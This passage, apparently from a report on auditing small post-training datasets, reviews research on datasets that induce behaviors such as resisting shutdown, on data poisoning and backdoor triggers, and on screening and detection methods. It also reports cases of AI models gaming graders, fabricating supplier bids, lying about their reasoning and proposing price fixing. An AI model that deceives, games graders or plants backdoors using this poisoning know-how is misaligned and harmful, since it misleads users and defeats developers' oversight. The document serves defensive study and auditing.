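Apart from accidents, such as a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, researchers had constructed most of the known cases by hand. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues automated the search. In November 2026, they released 6,575 datasets that raise one of eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving and writing like a person from the 19th century. They score each dataset in three ways:

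- Effect is how strongly a model shows the behavior after training. They fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA and sample a response to each of 75 to 96 test prompts. An LLM judge gives each response 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and the average has to exceed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the original model.
- Naturalness is how much the set resembles real post-training data. An LLM judge compares pairs of datasets, and the results give each one a rating like a chess player's.
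- Surprise is how often other models fail to predict the behavior from the data. In one version, three models choose from the list of eight behaviors. In another, a model lists four guesses of its own.

The main search method is evolutionary. One language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another turns each description into examples. The software trains a small model on each dataset, keeps the descriptions with the best scores and changes them slightly to produce the next generation. This took about 190,000 training runs. Other methods rewrite or select existing examples, sometimes with a teacher model whose system prompt describes the unwanted behavior. The search used a cheaper judge, and stronger models then rescored the 9,119 candidates.

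The judge rated many of the sets as natural as a sample of Tülu 3's SFT data, and all three models failed to identify the behavior for 20% of the sets. One such set begins with ideas for using up a rotisserie chicken and frozen peas. Training on it raised the model's score for encouraging drunk driving from about 0.10 to 0.224. Another set, which includes questions about thickening a beef stew and fixing a printer, was tested for encouraging self-harm. Only five of 80 test responses showed any sign of this behavior, but even a low rate would be serious in a deployed model.

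Some of these effects are less reliable than the size of the collection suggests, because a search over so many training runs will select some datasets that scored well by chance. Ye and colleagues retrained on 540 datasets from a later edition, which covers 18 behaviors and has a stricter threshold. Only 66% of the datasets passed that threshold again.

They also found that models trained on ordinary post-training data could exceed the original threshold for some behaviors. In the later edition, a model trained on a dataset therefore has to score clearly higher than models trained on random samples of Tülu 3 data. The original 6,575 datasets didn't have to pass this test, so some of them may have no more effect than any small set of assistant responses would. Rosser and Lee had the same problem with their coding-only training run.

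The effects extend beyond one small model. Ye and colleagues trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. In 72% of cases, the behavior rose significantly in all five. For the datasets that all three models had gotten wrong, the figure was 53%. These comparisons also used the original models as baselines, so ordinary effects of fine-tuning may account for part of the agreement.

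### What researchers and a language model could predict

To test whether people can foresee these effects, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and chose 64 datasets, eight for each behavior. Each participant read eight datasets, plus an obvious one as an attention check. For each dataset, they saw ten examples at first and could open the rest, then picked one of the eight behaviors as their prediction. Four participants failed the check, which left 168 predictions from 21 people.

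Random guessing among the eight behaviors would be right 12.5% of the time if only a dataset's target behavior counted as correct. Ye and colleagues later found that all 64 datasets raised at least one behavior besides the target, so they counted any behavior a dataset raised as correct. Datasets raised about four of the eight behaviors on average, which increased the chance level to about 50%.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
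|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target behavior | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any behavior the dataset raises | 50% | 63% | 86% |

The researchers did a little better than chance, by 8 points under the stricter rule and 13 points under the looser one. The 95% intervals for these differences are about 14 points wide.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% overstates how much it could tell from the data. When it missed the target behavior, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model trained on it resist shutdown, which is true of 43 of the 64 datasets. Giving that answer every time, without reading anything, would score 67%, higher than the researchers scored. The 57% for the target behavior is a better measure, and it is still far above both chance and the researchers' 21%. Larger models were not consistently better at the task.

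These results probably underestimate what a careful reviewer could do with an ordinary dataset. The search had favored datasets whose effects were hard to predict, and the study deliberately included many that other models had gotten wrong. Participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction and opened more than the first ten examples in only 35% of cases, while an auditor with 300 examples might spend days on them. However, participants chose from a list of eight behaviors, which an auditor wouldn't have. When Claude Opus 4.8 guessed without a list, none of its four guesses matched the target for 19% of the collection.

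### Forecasting from the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) have a forecaster estimate the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will make a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, more common. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure.

To find out which failures emerged, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure, with one misaligned option per question. A failure counted as emerging if the model picked the misaligned option significantly more often than before training and the increase was larger than harmless data would produce. This happened in about 22% of the test cases.

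Their forecaster combines four signals:

- α, the base rate, is how often this type of failure emerged in other training runs.
- γ is how coherently the dataset pushes toward this failure. An LLM auditor samples and searches the data and writes a report, and a second model scores the report.
- B is how strongly the data pushes toward misbehavior in general, measured as the highest γ for any type of failure.
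- b is how often the model already picks the misaligned option before training.

A logistic regression turns them into a probability:

p = σ(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b)

The weights w come from training runs on the 12 weaker models. Chen and colleagues then tested the forecaster on the five strongest models and on datasets they had not used to fit it.

The forecaster's AUROC, the ranking measure that Min and colleagues used for biased labels, was 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. The 17 frontier models asked the same question directly, with 100 of the training examples, scored between 0.48 and 0.653. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when also given the four signals, so most of the improvement in ranking seems to come from the signals rather than the regression.

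The regression mainly improved the probabilities themselves. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, was 0.134, compared with 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol given the same signals. Answering 22% every time would have scored about 0.17.

The regression relies almost entirely on B, so the forecaster is better described as a detector of generally corrupting data than as a predictor of particular side effects. Chen and colleagues had written misbehavior into ten of the datasets and mixed it into most of another 16, where it made up 10% to 50% of the examples. The responses were subtle enough to pass an automated monitor, but the misbehavior was still in the text for the forecaster to detect. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about cases like the bird names, where every example is harmless.

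The auditor could also miss a small group of bad examples, because it reads only 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000. If ten were bad, a random sample of 150 would miss all of them about one time in five. The auditor can also search the dataset, but it has to know what to search for. If the dataset had only 300 examples, the auditor could read them all.

Chen and colleagues also used the signals to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. A classifier given the forecast removed suspect conversations, and they trained four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, this method led to the least added misalignment of those they compared, though it tied with an ordinary classifier on one model. In some cases, removing the same number of conversations at random did about as well.

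It is unclear whether filtering helps in open conversation. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, an automated tool that probes a model over many turns. Training on the filtered data raised the model's score for concerning behavior by 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the unfiltered data, and the error bars overlapped. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice answers, which may not closely match how a model behaves in a long conversation. It also rates whole datasets, while filtering requires a decision about each example.

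### Screening with internal representations

A reviewer can also examine how the model itself represents the data. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors for this in 2025. They run a model with a system prompt that makes it evil and again with one that makes it kind, and subtract the average activations:

v = mean activation (evil) − mean activation (kind)

A reviewer can then score training responses with v, as in Kowal and colleagues' vector filter. This could detect a tone that a human reader would not think to report. But the reviewer still has to name the trait in advance, and a direction that works for one dataset may fail for another.

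Li and colleagues showed this with a related kind of direction, extracted from models that were already misaligned. Removing a model's own misalignment direction cut its rate of misaligned responses from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

Internal features can sometimes reveal a problem before a behavioral test does. When only 300 (5%) of Wang and colleagues' 6,000 examples were malicious, the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was already substantially more active. The comparison requires a trained model, so it can give an early warning but can't predict the problem before training.

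Bhalla and colleagues make predictions from preference data before training, without naming a trait first. They use a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active in each prompt and response, and group features that tend to occur together. For each type of prompt and each group of response features, they calculate

Δ = mean(u, prompts of this type) − mean(u, all other prompts)

where u is how much more active the features are in the preferred response than in the rejected one. Suppose the preferred responses to physics questions score 0.30 higher for flattery than the rejected ones, but only 0.05 higher on other subjects. Then Δ is 0.25, and the data appears to reward flattery specifically about physics. A person reading the pairs one at a time would struggle to notice such a difference, especially if each preferred response is only a little more flattering.

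A second version of the method starts from groups of response features and looks for the parts of the dataset that reward or penalize them. Bhalla and colleagues tested both versions on Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the SFT data and then on the preference pairs, and compared the predicted changes in features with the actual ones. The version that starts from response features explained 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9), and the version that starts from prompts explained 58%. The second figure is lower partly because some types of prompt are rare, often around 0.1% of the data. In Olmo Hybrid's preference data, 0.1% would be about 260 pairs.

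The screening found pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the model became less likely to refuse such requests after preference training. The screening also found narrower patterns, including flattery about speculative physics, fan fiction with questionable content, and links to resources on sensitive subjects. The links in the trained model's responses were almost always invented.

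These correlations don't show that the method can predict side effects as surprising as the bird names. Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, whereas a side effect appears outside the subject matter of the data. The method also needs many pairs. In a set of 300 pairs, a type of prompt with a frequency of 0.1% would usually not appear, and one with a frequency of 5% would give only 15 pairs to average.

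Correctly predicting a side effect doesn't guarantee that it can be prevented. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of the narrow behaviors, for example by subtracting a concept's score from the training reward. On average the behaviors became less common, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. The questionable fan fiction increased somewhat even after they removed the matching preference pairs. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, which the model had already trained on.

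## Poisoned examples: how few are enough

A poisoned example is one that someone has inserted or altered on purpose to give the model a hidden or harmful behavior. Many poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor. Researchers usually report an attack's success rate, the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the unwanted behavior.

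### Who could alter a small set

Anyone who handles the examples before training could poison them. A contractor could write a few harmful responses or reverse some preference labels. The author of a public dataset could include poisoned examples. A compromised teacher model could generate poisoned examples without the developer's knowledge, and an insider could edit the finished file. If a developer trains on users' ratings, users could also poison the data. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to teach a model false facts when it made up 10% of the preference data.

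An attacker can also delete examples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes this threat as little studied and notes that it works much like ordinary curation, in which developers remove unwanted items. If an insider removed the ten examples that teach caution about drug doses, a reviewer could read the other 290 and find nothing wrong with any of them.

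### The near-constant number in pretraining

Earlier researchers studying pretraining assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

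The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on models of every size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

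Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and more complicated behaviors may require more poisoned examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that when poison made up 0.01% of the data or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training. Those runs used a single random seed.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned ones. They summarized the results with a fitted formula:

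success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 60% success rate takes about 20 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 23 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula is more reliable for the trend than for exact values. It can't exceed 86%, but one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of the triggered requests. That model refused every harmful request without the trigger, and 93% of those with a similar-looking phrase instead.

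The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With a backdoor meant to make the model answer in German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For compliance with harmful requests, the amount of clean data again made little difference, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did.

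Later work has found similar numbers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 90 of 24,500 SFT examples, or 2% of the 4,500 refusals in the set, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that about 200 poisoned samples were enough in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, regardless of the dataset's size.

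The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if the training procedure stays the same. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples and found that the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 when they raised the learning rate sixteenfold. The order of the data also mattered. The attack on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When they all came first, later clean training weakened the backdoor until the success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. When they all came last, 100 were enough but 20 were not. If the learning rate declined over the run, poisoned examples at the end had little effect.

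### What a constant number means for 300 examples

A developer can't rely on a large clean dataset to dilute poison. But if an attack needs 50 examples regardless of the dataset's size, those 50 are much easier to find in a small dataset. The last column of the table shows how many randomly chosen examples a reviewer would have to read to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them.

| Size of dataset | Share if 20 are poisoned | Share if 50 are poisoned | Share if 90 are poisoned | Examples to read to find one of 50 |
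|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.7% | 16.7% | 30% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 9% | 57 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.005% | 0.009% | about 58,000 |

The row for 300 is an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues used datasets of at least 1,000 examples and trained for only one epoch. With several epochs, fewer poisoned examples might be enough.

The advantage of a small set also disappears if nobody reviews it separately. An attacker who controls 300 examples in a mix of a million can poison 50 of them, and the other 999,700 offer little protection. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every poisoned example they read. They probably will if the example complies with a dangerous request, but some poisoned examples are less obvious.

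### Poison that a reader might miss

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. The attack used no trigger and was meant to make the model mention something the attacker had chosen, such as a year or a country, whenever it did one kind of writing, such as composing a poem. They tested 16 variants on each of 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The average success rate for poems was 38.8%, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% on the variant that worked best against them. The averages for two kinds of story writing were 22% and 12.3%.

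Standard tests would not have revealed the attack. The chosen words appeared in about 0.5% of responses to other tasks, and benchmark scores changed by about one percentage point on average.

The ten examples were only 1% of the dataset, but they were the only training data for their task, which may be why so few were enough. In a set of 300, ten would be about 3%. A reader going through the set in random order might see ten acceptable poems, but would probably notice what they had in common if they were grouped together. The most effective variants were also the least subtle, because each text mentioned the chosen word or category five times. With a single mention, the average success rate was less than half as high.

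Auditors can therefore take some comfort when crude poison has to make up a large, visible share of the dataset, but much less when poison needs only ten ordinary-looking examples. The attack's success also varied with the training method, averaging 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues attribute this to LoRA concentrating its updates in fewer dimensions. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which could explain part of the difference, since the learning rate strongly affected the results on GPT-3.5-turbo.

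In a smaller experiment, reported in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two models to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. About 100 of the 1,100 alerts in their dataset were malicious alerts from one user, mislabeled as benign. Both models then classified every malicious test alert from that user as benign. Anyone could have found the poison by reading the data, but it was easy to miss in the test scores because the models' overall accuracy rose from 17–18% to 82.7% after fine-tuning.

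A comparison with models trained on clean data would have been more informative. Those models scored 96% and 86% overall, but one of them still misclassified 71% of that user's malicious alerts, so the attack was not the only reason for the failures.

### Clean examples can make poison stronger

Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference to their attacks, but in some cases mixing in clean data makes poison more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples in which the assistant exploits a flaw in how its work is graded, under a system prompt that tells it to focus on passing. With that prompt, 6.7% of the model's responses to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The researchers then kept only 194 of the examples and replaced the other 80% with honest answers to similar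 tasks under an ordinary system prompt. Misaligned responses rose from 6.7% to 15.7% with the original prompt but stayed at 4.5% with the ordinary one.

The effect was larger with outdated bird names. After training on 600 examples that answered a prompt containing a trigger with an outdated name, the model sounded like a person from the 19th century in at most 10% of its responses when the trigger was present. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with current bird names and no trigger, that figure rose to 71.9%. They describe the LLM judge in this experiment as lenient, so the increase is more reliable than the exact percentages.

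Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on poisoned examples can't tell whether the unusual behavior goes with the task or with the trigger, and tends to attribute it to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the trigger makes the difference. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L rises from 0.03 without clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. In a corresponding experiment on subliminal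 learning, the success rate rose from 0% to 72%.

This model still requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. With the same constants and only 50 of them, L can't exceed 0.03, however much clean data there is. Those constants describe one kind of experiment, so they don't show that 50 poisoned examples are safe elsewhere. But the experiments show that testing a suspect group alone can miss its effect. A developer who trains a model on 300 examples alone and sees no problem still has to test them in the mix where they will be used.

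### Why preference data has needed more poison

A poisoned SFT example contains the exact response the attacker wants. Annotators who poison preference data usually have less control, since they only choose between a model's responses.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator using the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 pairs. They added a trigger to some prompts and reversed the labels on those pairs, marking the harmful response as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, was enough to corrupt a 7-billion-parameter reward model. When the trigger was present, the model preferred the safer response only 42.5% of the time, compared with 73% without poisoning. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger did not fall.

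The backdoor was much harder to pass on to the language model. About 5% of the pairs, or 2,100, had to be poisoned before reinforcement learning produced a model that reliably gave harmful responses to the trigger. A corrupted reward model can only score responses the language model generates, so training can't reinforce a harmful response until one appears. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that this kind of training tolerates wrong labels because annotators disagree so often.

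DPO has no separate reward model, which removes one obstacle for the attacker. Using the same data, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, needed to poison 4% to 5% of the pairs when they chose pairs at random. When they chose the pairs that most affected training, poisoning 0.5% had a similar effect. Choosing those pairs required a model already trained on the clean data, which a contractor is unlikely to have, and the most influential pairs differed from one model to another. Without a trigger, even with the best selection method, they had to poison about 25% of the data to match poisoning half of it at random.

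| Training | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone (Rando and Tramèr) | 0.5% | Accuracy with the trigger falls below chance |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning (Rando and Tramèr) | About 5% | Backdoor works in the language model |
| DPO, random pairs (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 4% to 5% | Clearly more harmful responses with the trigger |
| DPO, selected pairs (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 0.5% | About the same |
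| DPO, random pairs (Sanderson and colleagues) | 2% | 100% success |

A model trained with DPO can also learn a poisoned preference but rarely produce the poisoned response. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the pairs were poisoned. After training, two models favored the attacker's response in about 99% of those pairs, but the attack's success rate remained limited, possibly because DPO rewards only an increase in one response's probability relative to the other's. Suppose the attacker's response has a probability of one in a million and the other response one in a thousand. If training lowers the second to one in ten million, the model prefers the attacker's response by ten to one but still gives it only once in a million times.

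Unlike Souly and colleagues, these experiments didn't vary dataset size, so they don't show whether an attacker needs 5% of the preference pairs or about 2,100 of them. In a set of 300 pairs, 5% would be 15 pairs, but an attacker who needed 2,100 could not succeed.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Small amounts of poison at two stages of training can combine. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training, with either DPO or reinforcement learning, reduced the success of their SFT backdoor to almost zero. But when they poisoned 0.5% of the SFT refusals, or about 22 examples, along with 1% of the preference pairs, the attack on a small Qwen model succeeded every time after DPO. With reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself but worked in larger models that already had the SFT backdoor. They conclude that clean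 preference training had deactivated the backdoor without removing it. Two reviewers who each checked one stage could therefore both decide the risk was negligible.

Other results on later training are mixed. Souly and colleagues reduced the attack success rate on a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30% with at least 100 examples that directly taught the opposite behavior. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), however, further fine-tuning on clean data only lowered the success rate of an attack on a reasoning model from 81% to 80%, and DPO lowered it from 60% to 56% in a smaller model. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors that grow stronger during clean reinforcement learning, even though the attacker has no access to that stage. Developers therefore can't assume that later training will remove the effects of a poisoned set.

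### Content filters and checks on the trained model

Automatic filters work best when poisoned examples contain something unusual, such as a strange string of characters or an openly harmful answer. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that filtering and anomaly detection are still largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically normal. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that some poison survived every content filter they tried, so they also recommend checking the trained model.

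Such checks are improving but still miss many attacks. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tests models, without access to their training data, for the kind of task-specific poison Sun and colleagues studied. It shortlists suspicious tasks, then examines what the model writes for each. It identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean ones.

| Poisoned examples in training | Models for which the method named the right task |
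|---|---|
| 10 | 11 of 36 |
| 30 | 22 of 36 |
| 50 | 23 of 36 |

Many of the misses were models in which the attack had not worked well. When the researchers supplied the right task, the method detected 49 of the 53 models in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. The weak results for ten examples are still a concern, because so few ordinary-looking examples are also the hardest for a reader to notice.

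*ToxScreen* (2026) compares ways of finding a hidden trigger in about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. They produced strings that made the model misbehave whether or not it had a backdoor. A simpler method, which tries candidate phrases and ranks them by how often they cause the unwanted behavior, found the trigger whenever the backdoor was effective. It works only if the trigger is among the candidates. The defenders in this benchmark had no access to the training data, but an auditor with a set of 300 examples can take the candidates from the prompts in those examples.

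## How to review a set of a few hundred examples

A reviewer can read every example in a set of 300, while a developer checking its whole training data has to sample it or rely on a language model's summaries. Anthropic's published reviews cover a different kind of data at that larger scale, but they show one way to divide the work between models and people.

### What Anthropic reviews

Anthropic's recent system cards describe a "training data review", and a card from early 2026 already listed one in its contents. These reviews cover the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, not curated examples.

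For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of such attempts. Tools based on Claude Opus 4.7 summarized the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. Anthropic used nearly the same method for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million transcripts from the final phase of training.

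| Model | Most notable finding |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Speculation about how to satisfy the grader, in about 0.1% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unreadable reasoning during long attempts at a few kinds of task |
| Claude Opus 5 | Confident answers that the model's own reasoning did not support |

Opus 4.8 sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or by working out the scoring formula and optimizing for it. In one attempt at a cube-folding puzzle, Opus 5 guessed the answer and then told the user it had compared the diagonals on the faces.

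Claude models also read about 400 of the Opus 5 transcripts in full, and a person checked the notable claims. If a pattern occurs in 0.1% of attempts, 400 random transcripts would include it only about a third of the time. Finding rare patterns therefore depends mostly on the summaries, and reviewers are likely to miss anything the summarizing model leaves out.

A reviewer can correct or delete a curated example before training begins. A reinforcement learning transcript records something the model has already done, so if the grader rewarded a bad attempt, the developer has to fix the task or the grader. Finding no problems in the transcripts is also little evidence that a curated set is sound. If ten supervised examples taught the model to guess about drug doses, the guessing would appear in the transcripts only if some of the tasks involved doses.

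Other developers have published different kinds of evidence. Ai2 releases its post-training data, so outsiders such as Murray and colleagues can review it. Google DeepMind researchers have traced two of Gemini 3 Flash's behaviors to the responses used in training, and OpenAI researchers have looked for early signs of misalignment inside GPT-4o. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI studies are research projects, so they don't show how either company routinely checks its data.

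### The business training behind Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty

Anthropic also monitors how different parts of training affect a model's behavior. In one case, it found that training Claude Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resisting hostile AI agents had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, so it left that training out of Opus 4.8.

The difference was visible in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and set prices, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs, which makes the test, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that several earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.7, had used deception to win. It found no such deception in Opus 4.8, which still took part in price cartels but did so less often than its predecessors.

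The new model also earned much less. The table shows final balances at two levels of effort, the setting that controls how much work the model puts into a task.

| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. It was also somewhat less resistant than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, but Anthropic's additional safeguards closed that gap. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that removing the training probably caused this decline too.

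Anthropic's statement is good evidence that the business training contributed to the dishonesty, since the company could examine both the training and the model. But the card doesn't compare two models that differ only in that training, so outsiders can't tell how large its effect was. They also can't attribute the whole fall in earnings to its removal, because the two versions differ in other ways. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Anthropic classes as a test of image understanding, and business training seems unlikely to affect that. The case shows that narrow training can have a broad side effect, but not that a few hundred examples were enough to cause it, because Anthropic doesn't say how much training it removed.

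Later models again behaved dishonestly in the same kind of test. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted lower prices. It was also the only model to propose price fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers.

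These results don't show whether new business training, the test's instructions to maximize profit or something else was the cause. They suggest that a developer who removes harmful data should keep testing later models for the same behavior. Removing the data also took away a useful skill. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.8 card that it was working on training that would improve business ability without the dishonesty. For a small set, the equivalent would be to keep the negotiation examples and rewrite the responses so that the assistant bargains hard without lying.

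### Eight steps for a set of 300

The procedure below is a proposal that combines methods from earlier sections into a single review. Some of its steps are already common, but nobody has tested the procedure as a whole. The costs are rough estimates for 300 SFT examples of about 500 tokens each.

| Step | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check where the examples came from | Half a day, if records exist | Established for whole datasets; a proposal for single examples |
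| 2. Have two people read everything | 30 hours | Reading data is established; two independent readings of a full set are a proposal |
| 3. Have language models read everything | Half a day | Established |
| 4. Search for accidental correlations | One day | Research method |
| 5. Add counterexamples | Two days for 60 | Research method |
| 6. Retrain without each author's or topic's examples | About 100 short training runs | Research method; a proposal as a routine check |
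| 7. Test the trained model broadly | Two days | Established |
| 8. Sign off and record the version | Two hours | Version control is established in software; approval for one specific training mix is a proposal |

The steps that involve training come late because every correction to the data would make their results out of date.

### Origins

A script can confirm within seconds that every example has a complete record and that its text still matches the stored fingerprint. A person then looks into the exceptions, such as 12 examples with no named writer, and counts how many examples each writer or teacher model produced, because the model may pick up the habits of a contractor who wrote many of them. The script should also search the rest of the training data for copies, because a copy in midtraining could hide the effect of later removing the example from the set.

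Checking each example's record can reveal missing consent, an unrecorded teacher model or an edit that nobody approved. It can't detect a harmful example whose record is accurate, and it will often miss a false record. The evidence for this step is indirect. The Data Provenance Initiative's 2023 audit showed how often public datasets lack basic information, but it didn't test whether better records lead to better models.

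### Reading all 300

A reviewer who is short of time might read a random sample. If b of N examples are bad and the reviewer reads n of them, the probability of missing every bad one is

P(miss all) = C(N − b, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n examples from N. With five bad examples in 300, a sample of 60 leaves a probability of

(240 × 239 × 238 × 237 × 236) / (300 × 299 × 298 × 297 × 296) ≈ 0.32

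so a reviewer who reads a fifth of the set would see none of the bad examples about 32% of the time.

| Examples read | Time at three minutes each | Chance of missing 1 of 1 | Chance of missing all 5 | Chance of missing all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 hours | 80% | 32% | 10% |
| 150 | 7.5 hours | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 240 | 12 hours | 20% | 0.03% | Almost 0 |
| 300 | 15 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

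Reading 135 examples gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the five. That might be enough to reject the whole set, but a reviewer who wants to repair it has to find all five. Reading everything takes only 15 hours, so there is little reason to sample.

Review time depends on the length of each example. In three minutes, a reviewer can read a 500-token example (about 375 words) carefully once, but doesn't have time to look up facts. Preference pairs take about twice as long because the reviewer has to compare two responses. Xiao and colleagues' 78 recorded work sessions average 42,400 tokens each, so reading them all at 240 words a minute would take over 170 hours.

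The table's figures also apply only if reviewers recognize every bad example they read. If each reviewer recognized 70% of them, one reviewer would find all five only 17% of the time. Two reviewers who make independent mistakes would together recognize 91% and find all five 62% of the time.

Two independent readings also give an estimate of what both readers missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If one reader finds A bad examples, the other finds B, and C of these are the same, the estimated total is

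total ≈ A × B / C

If one reader finds six bad examples and the other finds five, with three in common, the estimated total is ten. Together they have found eight, so about two may remain. The estimate is rough with such small counts, and it is too low if some bad examples are hard for anyone to recognize. It is valid only if neither reader sees the other's notes until both have finished.

It helps to read the set twice, once in random order and once sorted by task. The random order keeps readers from getting used to one subject, and sorting makes repetition easier to see, such as ten poems that all mention the same country. Readers should also start with a written list of the situations the set is meant to cover. Without one, they might not notice that someone has deleted the examples about drug doses.

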